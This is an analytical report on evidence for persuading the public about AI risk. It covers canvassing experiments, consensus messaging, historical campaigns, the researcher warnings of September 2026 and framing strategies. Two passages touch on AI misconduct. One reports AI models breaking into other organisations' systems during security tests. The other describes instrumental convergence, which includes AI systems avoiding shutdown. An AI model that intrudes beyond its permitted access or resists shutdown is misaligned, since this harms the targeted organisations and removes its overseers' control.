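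Three larger experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters, looked for the part of the conversation that mattered. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views differ:

| Topic and place | What canvassers used | Effect | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami | Stories, video and arguments | 0.16 | 3 months |
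| Unauthorised immigrants, Tennessee and California | Stories and arguments | 0.08 | 3 to 6 months |
| Unauthorised immigrants, Tennessee and California | Arguments only | 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero | 3 to 6 months |
| Transgender people, four areas | Participants' stories, a video story and arguments | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, four areas | A video story and arguments | 0.08 | 1 month |
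| Transgender people, by phone | Stories and arguments | 0.04 | 1 month |

An effect of 0.08 is modest. In the immigration experiment, the average share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The later effects were at most about half as large as the effect in Miami, perhaps because the organisations involved had less experience.

Arguments alone had almost no effect, although the canvassers corrected the same misconceptions and made the same case as in the conversations with stories. The conversations with stories were longer, at 11 minutes against 5, but length does not seem to explain the difference. In the four-area experiment, conversations that used only the video story were shorter than the full ones and worked about as well. Kalla and Broockman suggest that people resist arguments because giving way means admitting a mistake, while a story gives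 them less to argue with and a listener who does not judge makes it easier to change position.

Campaigners originally thought that the voter's own story mattered most. *Deep Canvassing Primer* (Fleischer, Keating and colleagues, 2016), a guide that Broockman and Kalla helped write, calls it a misconception that the canvasser's story matters most. But *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) separated three uses of stories and found support for hearing about another person's experience, known as perspective-getting. Kalla has since told The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, that the canvasser's personal story is the most important one, whoever the canvasser is.

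The cost per person moved is uncertain. Fleischer and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a conversation costs $10 and changes one mind in 20, which comes to $200 per person. At that rate, a group that wanted a million new supporters would need 20 million conversations and $200 million, about twice what the industry's network of political funds had at its launch in 2025. But $200 per person is still far less than the $8,000 per vote that the same $10 contact would cost at the general-election rate of one voter in 800.

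Campaign groups sometimes advertise how much more effective their methods are than the average campaign's. People's Action (2020) reported that its deep canvassing moved Donald Trump's vote margin by 3.1%, and estimated that this was 102 times as effective per person as the average presidential persuasion programme. This multiple is large mainly because the average programme has almost no effect.

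Chatbots might make such conversations cheaper. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had an AI system talk to 1,108 American adults about either immigration or smartphones. Immediately afterwards, prejudice was 0.12 standard deviations lower in the immigration group. The effect was similar to that of human canvassers, but it was measured too soon to show much about whether it lasts for months. A group that warns people about powerful AI might also find it awkward to use a chatbot to persuade them.

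It is unclear whether deep canvassing would work for existential risk. Transgender people and immigrants can describe what has happened to them, and a voter can recall being judged or needing help, but nobody has lived through human extinction. Kalla and Broockman raise the same doubt about climate change, where personal stories may be hard to find. The method also had no effect in an experiment on abortion. Someone campaigning about AI risk could tell a story about a frightened researcher or a child harmed by a chatbot. But the child's story concerns a different danger, and a voter might have no experience comparable to the researcher's to offer in return.

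### Opponents and backfire

Advocates sometimes fear that opponents will become more hostile if argued with, and there is some scientific basis for this. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published an experiment in which people read mock news articles about Iraq. Conservatives who saw a correction stating that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had. This became known as the backfire effect.

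Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the backfire effect. In a study published in 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found a similar result for opinions about policy, which are harder to change than beliefs about facts. They gave people evidence about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no general tendency for people to harden their views when the evidence contradicted them.

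Coppock argues more broadly in the book *Persuasion in Parallel* that people on both sides of an issue tend to move in the direction of new information, by similar and usually small amounts. With Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, Coppock tested 49 political advertisements on about 34,000 people, mostly during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The effects differed little between Democrats and Republicans, or between attack and positive advertisements.

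Newspaper opinion articles were much more persuasive. In experiments that Coppock published with Emily Ekins and David Kirby in 2018, articles moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted at least a month. Democrats and Republicans again moved in the same direction. The articles may have succeeded where arguments in the immigration experiment failed because they gave readers a developed case on subjects such as transport funding and taxes, which many had probably thought little about. Most Americans have heard the arguments about immigration many times. On this evidence, AI risk has more in common with transport funding than with immigration, so a good written argument may still persuade some people.

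Coppock's results are hard to reconcile with the second half of Zaller's model, in which attentive people reject messages that clash with their values. This may be partly because the researchers in these experiments made sure everyone received the message. Outside an experiment, opponents may avoid the message or hear a rebuttal from their own side soon afterwards. They could then seem impossible to persuade, even though the argument alone would have shifted their views slightly.

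A small shift in opinion rarely turns an opponent into a supporter. Suppose that supporters of a pause average 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, opponents average 30, and an argument adds three points to each person's score. The averages become 73 and 33, so the groups are still 40 points apart, and only people who started just below the midpoint change sides. A campaign can therefore hope to soften opposition in a hostile audience, but it is more likely to find new supporters among the undecided.

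Messages sometimes repel people. In an experiment in North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which public toilets transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to move towards the Democratic candidate and white voters away. Kalla and Broockman caution that the difference may have been due to chance. The organisation had not expected this result, and it removed many white voters from its list. Without the experiment, it would have kept delivering the flyers to them.

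### Arguments about AI risk

In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how warnings about existential risk affect people's other worries about AI. They ran three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about the harms AI causes now. Participants worried more about the immediate harms than the catastrophic risks throughout.

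The result answers the common objection that campaigning on extinction distracts people from problems such as discrimination by algorithms. An individual can evidently worry about both. Institutions may find this harder, because a regulator with a fixed staff has to choose which cases to pursue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, counts Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how such warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

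The experiments show that even headlines can raise concern about catastrophe. But most voters who already think extinction is likely give AI little priority, so the campaign's greater need is to get concerned voters to prioritise the issue. A headline that convinced more voters that extinction is likely would help only if some of them gave AI more priority than most existing believers do.

Survey experiments also test persuasion under favourable conditions. Participants read the material they are given, see no opposing reply, and usually answer questions immediately afterwards. Kalla and Broockman found that effects measured under similar conditions, early in a campaign and immediately after contact, tended to vanish. Evidence from other subjects suggests that effects can last from a week after a television advertisement to several months after a good conversation, and the effects of arguments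 about AI could fall anywhere in that range.

Researchers could use the Miami trial's design to test how far an argument about AI risk changes people's minds. They could present the argument, interview participants again after one month and three months, and show them an industry advertisement between the two interviews. Asking participants to rank AI against other issues would also show whether the argument had changed their priorities. Advocates could run this test with a few thousand people before spending millions on a message.

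## When experts are the messengers

Most experiments on persuasion vary the message, but a campaign also chooses who delivers it. Most people cannot check claims about radiation, tooth decay or machine learning themselves, so they depend on someone who can. They give weight to an expert's word if they believe the expert understands the subject and has no reason to mislead them. When experts disagree in public, people also need to know which view most experts hold.

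In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. Some were told that an article on whether atomic submarines were practicable came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, the articles won over a net 23% of readers when attributed to trusted sources and about 7% when attributed to distrusted ones. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Readers seemed to remember the argument but forget who had made it. A respected name can evidently help a claim gain acceptance at first, but the advantage may not last.

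### Telling people that experts agree

Climate campaigners have thoroughly tested how far agreement among experts persuades the public. About 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet, but most people guess a lower figure. Consensus messaging, which tells people the real figure, corrects that guess. In a 2015 paper reporting an experiment on 1,104 Americans, the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues called the belief that scientists agree a "gateway belief". In their model, people who learn of the agreement become surer that climate change is real, human-made and worrying, and these beliefs then raise their support for action.

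Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studied science communication, disputed this chain of effects after reanalysing the data in 2017. People who had read the message gave higher estimates of the scientists' agreement, but their own beliefs and support for action did not differ significantly from those of people who had not read it.

In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues, van der Linden among them, reported a much larger test on 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some participants read the 97% figure, and others also read that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. The 97% message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 and their worry by about 0.05. It had no direct effect on support for public action, and adding the 88% figure made no difference.

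The effect on people's own belief was at most about a fifth as large as the effect on their perception that scientists agree. If the effect shrank by the same proportion between belief and support for a policy, the effect on support would be about 0.02 standard deviations, which a study of this size could easily miss. The gateway model may therefore be right but of little use to a campaigner who needs votes.

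Other studies have had similar results. In 2022, Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled 43 experiments that told people scientists agree about climate change, vaccines or genetically modified food. The messages had an effect size of 0.55 on perceived agreement among scientists and 0.12 on belief in the facts. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 interventions, including a consensus message, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. None made people work harder at a tedious task that paid for real trees.

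In the 27-country study, the message had larger effects on people who distrusted climate scientists and on people on the political right, apparently because they started with the lowest estimates. It did not polarise anyone. It also had larger effects on people who were unfamiliar with it, so a similar message about AI might do better than one about climate change, which many people have heard before.

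### When party leaders send a different signal

The public usually hears from politicians as well as experts. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz asked whether voters choose politicians who share their views or adopt the views of politicians they already support. A single survey can't distinguish the two, because either process leaves voters agreeing with their candidates, so Lenz used repeated interviews with the same people. In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. Voters who learned the candidates' positions on the plan seldom switched candidates. More often, they adopted their own candidate's position.

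In early 2017, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope ran an experiment that relied on Donald Trump's habit of taking both sides of an issue. They told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy, such as a higher minimum wage, and told others that he supported the conservative alternative. Republicans tended to move towards whichever position they were told was his, and those who knew less about politics moved more.

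Republicans and Democrats did not differ greatly over climate change when scientists first raised it. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that just under half of each party thought global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Scientists had grown more certain over the decade, so the content of their message cannot explain why Republicans became more doubtful.

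Robert Brulle and colleagues tracked public concern about climate change through 74 surveys taken between 2002 and 2010. Politicians' statements and votes had a large influence on it, as did the state of the economy, but the publication of scientific information had very little. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula then studied who appeared in American news coverage of climate change. Politicians appeared far more often than the organised sceptics whom many campaigners blame, and Democrats sent a clear message while Republicans were still sending mixed ones. Republican voters tended to become more sceptical after prominent Democrats spoke up. On this account, they were reacting against the other party more than following their own. The organised sceptics may still have influenced Republican politicians in private, which news coverage would not show.

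Opinion on AI may be starting to divide in the same way. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in June 2025. But on existential risk, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, leaving a 17-point gap.

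Polls differ on whether views of AI's dangers divide along party lines. In the third week of September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A CBS News survey conducted by YouGov in the same week found that views did not closely follow partisanship. In Public First's poll, equal shares of Trump and Harris voters thought destruction was almost certain. Republicans seem about as willing as Democrats to say that AI is dangerous in principle, but less likely to consider the danger grave.

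Party leaders had not settled into two camps by then either. The Blaze reports that Trump rejected Sanders's proposed ban, saying America should lead the AI race. But the Trump ally Steve Bannon joined Sanders in calling for federal action, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Possible Democratic presidential candidates were dodging the idea of a pause in August, according to the headline of Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, wholehearted Democratic support for a pause could put Republican voters off it. Advocates could measure this risk cheaply by asking people about the same bill with and without Sanders's name on it.

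### Dentists at the ballot box

In January 1945 Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to add fluoride to its water to prevent tooth decay. The researchers had planned a trial of at least ten years, but early results looked good, and the US Public Health Service and the American Dental Association endorsed fluoridation in 1950. The American Medical Association followed in 1951. Yet opponents forced local referendums, and voters rejected fluoridation in well over half of those held in the 1950s and 1960s.

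Opponents said that fluoride was a poison and that fluoridation was forced medication, and some saw a communist plot. A few medical experts sided with them, such as the allergist George Waldbott, who believed that fluoridated water made patients ill. Dentists who supported fluoridation stood to lose business if people had fewer cavities, which ought to have made them credible, but opponents claimed that aluminium companies were behind it because they wanted to dispose of a waste product.

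Some social scientists thought that voters were protesting against powerful people in general. Harvey Sapolsky gave a simpler explanation in *Science* in 1968. Voters heard people with medical titles contradict one another and could not tell who was right. Someone who is unsure whether a chemical in the tap water is dangerous has a good reason to vote against it. In a later experiment that supports Sapolsky's argument, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for an environmental policy.

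Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal compared hundreds of cities in *The Politics of Community Conflict* (1969). Fluoridation did best where a council or an official could adopt it without a referendum, and where the mayor supported it publicly. Cities that involved the public more widely tended to reject it. Some promoters had already reached the same conclusion. In 1951 Frank Bull, Wisconsin's state dental director, advised colleagues from other states to keep fluoridation out of referendums if they could.

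The dentists succeeded mainly where they had to convince officials, and failed with voters who were also hearing from a dissenting doctor. By 2022 about 72% of Americans on public water systems received fluoridated water, but voters in many places had never approved it, and it remained open to attack. Portland, Oregon, rejected fluoridation by 61% to 39% in 2013. Utah and Florida banned it in 2025, shortly after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of fluoridation, became federal health secretary.

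AI safety advocates are in some ways closer to the opponents of fluoridation than to the dentists, because they ask people to refuse something that may be dangerous. Doubt can therefore work in their favour. If two AI researchers disagree about whether a system could kill everyone, a cautious voter may favour slowing down. This advantage would shrink if the industry convinced voters that a pause was the risky choice because it would delay cures or let China get ahead.

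### The atomic scientists

The scientists who built the atomic bomb had more prestige after August 1945 than perhaps any experts before or since. Many of them wanted civilian rather than military control of atomic energy in the United States, and international control of it everywhere. They helped win civilian control within a year.

In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted. It would have allowed serving officers to run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for security breaches. The House committee planned to finish its hearings in one day. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence supported the bill, but many younger scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratories in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were appalled. They went to Washington, explained nuclear physics to members of Congress and reporters, and formed what became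 the Federation of American Scientists.

The bill stalled, and in December Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new special committee, introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. When news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the military's case, Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed giving a military board broad powers of review. By then the scientists had built an alliance with unions, churches and women's organisations, whose members helped send the Senate tens of thousands of letters. Vandenberg accepted a weaker version, and President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act fell short of what the scientists wanted, because it kept a military liaison committee and imposed strict secrecy.

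Efforts to establish international control of nuclear technology began promisingly. In March 1946 a group that included Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own all the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, such as uranium mines and enrichment plants. Bernard Baruch, whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June, added that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and rejected intrusive inspection. The talks had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

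Congress could settle the question of civilian control by itself. The scientists had one bill to oppose, another to support, and a president who came to agree with them. Their demand fitted Americans' existing dislike of military government and did not require anybody to give up the bomb. Their unity mattered less than it might seem, since the three most famous physicists in the debate had at first taken the other side.

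International control of the bomb needed Stalin's consent, which scientists could not win by writing to American senators. It also required Americans to share what they knew about building the bomb. Scientists explained repeatedly that other countries would soon work this out for themselves, but polls showed large majorities for keeping it secret. The historian Paul Boyer argues in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the scientists' warnings even worked against them. The scientists had frightened people to win support for international control, but frightened people could just as easily conclude that their own country needed more and better bombs.

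A campaign for an American regulator of AI resembles the first fight, and a campaign for an international pause resembles the second. Boyer's argument applies especially to the campaign for a pause. A voter who comes to believe that superintelligence will be immensely powerful may decide that the United States has to build it first.

### What AI experts agree on

AI campaigners have no survey result comparable to the climate scientists' 97%. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025, and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone could accept that statement and still oppose any restriction on AI. Despite this agreement, Field found two camps, one that saw AI as a tool that people can control and another that saw it as an agent that might escape control.

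Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts, so Field suggests that explaining them better would help. But the link may also arise because researchers who find the subject far-fetched read less about it. With 111 respondents, the result also depends heavily on who chose to answer.

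In late 2023, 2,778 published AI researchers answered a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, while 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. A campaigner could truthfully quote the first result and an industry group the second. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so experts may have changed their minds.

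Joint statements can also conceal disagreement. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It received more than 30,000 signatures. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, asked the first hundred signatories why they had signed. Relatively few of those who replied worried that AI would soon threaten humanity. Many did not expect a pause, and signed to start a debate or because they thought the companies were moving too fast.

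A letter like this can impress people with its number of signatories, but journalists can easily find one who rejects its most frightening claim. Advocates could avoid this problem by asking signatories to endorse less. For example, people with different worries can honestly sign a statement that governments should be able to slow AI development if it doesn't specify why they might need to. But readers can't tell from such a statement how many signatories fear extinction.

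Suspicion of the industry also makes advocacy harder for experts, because many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that sell it. A Quinnipiac University poll found in September 2026 that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people for Anthropic in late 2025, and 15% trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about the technology, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

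People have specific reasons for this suspicion. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to prompt regulation that would burden their smaller competitors. Warning that a product might end the world can also be good advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful. When Anthropic's staff issued their warnings in September, the company was preparing to go public and hoped to be valued at $2 trillion. According to Newsit's *Σάλος με παραίτηση ερευνητή από την Anthropic* (2026), a Greek report, the company had emphasised responsible development to attract investors.

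Experiments suggest that people are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that even a convicted criminal could persuade people when he argued for stronger courts. By this standard, a researcher who gives up a well-paid job should be more convincing than a chief executive who keeps one. But judging by the dentists' experience, determined opponents will suggest a hidden motive in either case.

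### The warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate but did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) adds that he suggested a temporary ban on improving what models can do and denied that the warning was a marketing stunt.

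Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Others then spoke out, though they did not all have the same fear. Common Dreams quotes Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, on researchers who believe their work could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said AI could go badly in many ways, and Jonathan Richard Schwarz, also formerly of DeepMind, was concerned about a few laboratories having too much power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed.

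This looks like a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that lets them compare people before and after it. The first poll to appear, by Data for Progress on the Sanders and Casar bill, can't be used for that comparison. It came out the day after Coxon resigned, and although Common Dreams gives no interview dates, a polling firm would normally need more than a day to interview 1,300 voters and write up the results. Most or all of the interviews therefore probably came before the warning. Even if they had all come after it, there was no earlier result to compare them with, because Sanders and Casar had announced the bill only the week before.

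Two pollsters repeated a question within the same year. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a monthly change in the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society. Quinnipiac asked in March, and again later, whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported the March result that month. YouGov's question on the end of humanity is the closest to Coxon's warning, but its earlier figures are from 2023.

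| Question | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters and Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, 17–20 September 2026 | +3 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, published 30 September 2026 | −2 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, 2026 | +19 |
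| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, 2026 | −1 |

The "new high" in the Reuters headline reflects a three-point rise between two polls. Each poll had a margin of error of about three points, so the margin on the difference is about four, and the true change could have been anything from a one-point fall to a seven-point rise. Quinnipiac described its result as little changed. Neither poll shows that the warnings had an effect, although they could have missed a small one.

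In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the story that major AI companies were calling for slower development, though some will have exaggerated. Even if the warnings caused the full three-point rise, and all of it occurred among people who said they had followed the story, only about one in 23 of them changed their answer.

The questions may also have been the wrong ones. Someone could learn from Hubinger that AI might kill everyone in ten years and still say that its impact on society today is mixed. YouGov's question avoids this problem, but three years passed between its two readings. The earlier reading may also not be a clean baseline. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults the question on 3 April 2023, within days of the headlines about the pause letter, so if the comparison starts there, both readings followed an expert warning.

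Many other events in 2026 could have changed people's minds. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test, and Anthropic then admitted that its models had done the same to three organisations. In August, OpenAI said its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. More than 1,000 AI researchers, including Coxon, had signed a call for governments to prepare a way to slow development. Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and candidates fought over data centres before the November elections. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Sanders and Bannon appeared at the same forum in Washington in mid-September.

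Concern was also rising long before this. Quinnipiac's 55% in March was 11 points higher than its figure for April 2025. YouGov found in June 2025 that Americans were increasingly likely to expect AI to harm society. Gallup (2026) reports that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Given that trend, a pollster would expect a rise of a point or two over several weeks even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic.

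Neither short-term comparison shows a clear change, so there is no established effect to track over time. The November exit polls are not directly comparable with Quinnipiac's September poll, because NBC asked voters about AI's effect on society, while Quinnipiac asked all adults about its effect on their daily lives. Two-thirds of NBC's respondents said AI would do more harm than good, compared with 53% of Quinnipiac's, but this difference does not establish an increase. A better test would repeat The Argument's questions from early June about the likelihood of extinction and the importance of AI, to show whether people had changed their beliefs, their priorities, or neither.

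Politicians responded more visibly than the public did. Sanders cited the researchers' warnings as evidence for federal intervention. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan who had already campaigned against data centres, repeated Coxon's phrase about companies gambling with people's lives and called for a pause. This gave the warnings a larger audience, but many voters will have heard them from a Democrat running for office rather than from a scientist who had just quit.

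## Appealing to concerns people already have

The researchers who spoke out in September 2026 asked the public to trust them and take on a new worry, and AI still came last among voters' concerns that month. A campaign can instead link its message to something its audience already believes or cares about, such as their jobs or children. Sociologists call this frame alignment. A frame is the way a message defines a problem, its cause and its remedy.

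David Snow and three colleagues introduced the idea of frame alignment in 1986, drawing on fieldwork with religious movements, peace activists and neighbourhood groups. They thought earlier theorists had focused on whether people had a grievance and neglected how people interpreted it. If two neighbours lose their jobs to the same software, one may blame bad luck and the other the company that sold it, and only the second has a reason to join a campaign. Snow and his colleagues described four forms of alignment: bridging, amplification, extension and transformation.

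Frame bridging connects a campaign with people who already share its view but have had no contact with it, so the campaign needs to invite them more than persuade them. In February 2026 PauseAI marched past AI companies' offices in London with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes three picture-book authors and illustrators who came because AI companies were copying their work. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they disagreed about many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

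Amplification strengthens a belief that people hold but rarely act on. Outside Meta's offices, the march's host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and they shouted "no" each time. The host was reminding people of their existing distrust of social media companies and applying it to AI.

In frame extension, a campaign widens its aims to include something its audience wants. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a summary of American focus groups, describes a package of policies that includes government testing of AI systems and more local say over data centres. Having a local say gives a person who is worried about a data centre a reason to support the rest of the package, though it would not stop a company from training a dangerous model somewhere else. The campaign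 then has to work for the added demand, because its new supporters will notice if it does not.

Transformation means replacing the way people understand something, and a campaign needs it when its message makes no sense given their present beliefs. Someone who regards AI as a consumer product would have to start seeing it as closer to a nuclear weapon, a comparison that PauseAI's Irina Tavera made at the march. Transformation is the most difficult form, but campaigners may not need it often. About six in ten Americans already see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, so for them the task is closer to amplification.

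### A forged charter from the Tsar

Russian socialists of the 1870s tried to change peasants' beliefs, and a few later tried to exploit those beliefs instead. In the summer of 1874, at least a thousand and perhaps several thousand young people, many of them students, went to the villages to preach socialism. They became known as populists, and many dressed as peasants and learned a trade so that they could live among the villagers.

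The students had some reason to expect a welcome, because they and the peasants both wanted the peasants to have more land. The peasants had gained their freedom from serfdom in 1861, but many had received too little land and owed the state decades of payments for it. But many also believed that the Tsar wanted to give them more and that nobles and officials were preventing him, so a student who called for his overthrow was attacking the person they were counting on for land.

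In his memoirs, Peter Kropotkin recorded a story about these efforts told by Sergei Kravchinsky, a former artillery officer. Kravchinsky met a peasant driving a sleigh and began quoting the Bible to prove that the man should refuse to pay taxes and revolt. The peasant whipped up his horse, and Kravchinsky ran after him, still talking, until he was out of breath.

No village rose in revolt, and the police arrested hundreds of the populists. Peasants' indifference and caution probably explain more of the failure than hostility does. The historian Daniel Field studied the police records and found the peasants less hostile than in the legend, in which they handed the populists over themselves.

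Yakov Stefanovich tried another approach in the Chigirin district, south-east of Kiev. Peasants there were already fighting officials over how to divide the land, and the authorities had arrested the messengers they sent to the Tsar. Stefanovich posed as a peasant and offered to take their complaint to the Tsar himself. He came back with a secret charter that he and his friends had forged. In it, the Tsar told the peasants that he wanted them to have the land, that the nobles were defying him, and that they should form secret armed brotherhoods to seize it. By the summer of 1877 about a thousand peasants had joined and sworn an oath, more than any other populist group organised that decade.

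The forged charter succeeded because the peasants already wanted the land, blamed the nobles and trusted the Tsar, so it only had to give them permission to act. Stefanovich also succeeded because he was recruiting peasants who had sent a delegation to the Tsar, and who were angrier and better organised than most of those the students had met in 1874. Field suspected that peasants professed faith in the Tsar partly because it gave them an excuse if the authorities caught them. If he was right, the charter was useful even to recruits who didn't believe it.

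The police discovered the plot in 1877 and arrested hundreds of peasants. Stefanovich and two associates escaped from prison the following year. The peasants had taken the greater risk, and had done so because they believed something the organisers knew was false. Many other populists disapproved of the method for this reason. It also did little for socialism, because a successful revolt would have left Stefanovich with a thousand armed men loyal to the Tsar.

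An AI safety group that recruits people over data centres' water use is not deceiving them if its claims about water are true and it is open about its other aims. It comes closer to Stefanovich's position if it exaggerates a harm it privately considers minor, or if it would be satisfied with a law that restricted superintelligence and left the data centres running. A fair test is whether the recruits would still support the group after reading its strategy papers. Trippenbach and colleagues pass part of this test because they published their plan to win support for measures against catastrophic risk by campaigning on everyday harms.

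### Which harms make people willing to act

To use existing concerns, a campaign has to know which of them lead to action. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, ran a randomised trial on this question among 3,467 British adults and reported the results in March 2026. It registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. In its own article for Waging Nonviolence, *The data center fight is going global* (2026), the group says it tested 11 arguments about harms from AI, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. Environmental harm did most to make people willing to act.

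*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder, gives several scores from the trial's index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest of all.

These scores are not percentages of people. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that Social Change Lab scaled the index to its strongest argument. We can conclude that the extinction argument moved people about a seventh as far as the environmental one only if zero on the index means no effect. Even then, the index doesn't show how large the effects were, because the environmental argument would score 100 whether it raised the share of people willing to act by two percentage points or by twenty.

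The sample size also limits how finely the trial could rank the harms. If each person read one argument, each argument had about 315 readers. Two groups of that size must differ by about 0.16 standard deviations before chance is an unlikely explanation, and many of canvassing's effects on people's views are only half that size. The trial is therefore more reliable for comparing harms at opposite ends of the index than harms with similar scores.

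By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention, but the overall figure doesn't show which arguments persuaded people to sign, or how many would have signed without reading any.

According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act. People were also more willing to act if the harm was happening now rather than later, and if it affected others for whom they felt responsible. These findings are weaker than the ranking of arguments because Social Change Lab could randomly assign people an argument but not an emotion, and people inclined to protest may simply be quicker to anger.

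Transformer reports that the group's research also found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. Environmental harm ranked first on a different outcome, so the two findings do not conflict. A person may find an armed robot more frightening than a data centre but have no idea what to do about it, whereas a data centre needs planning permission and the council holds a public meeting. Autonomous weapons may also inspire more fear than anger.

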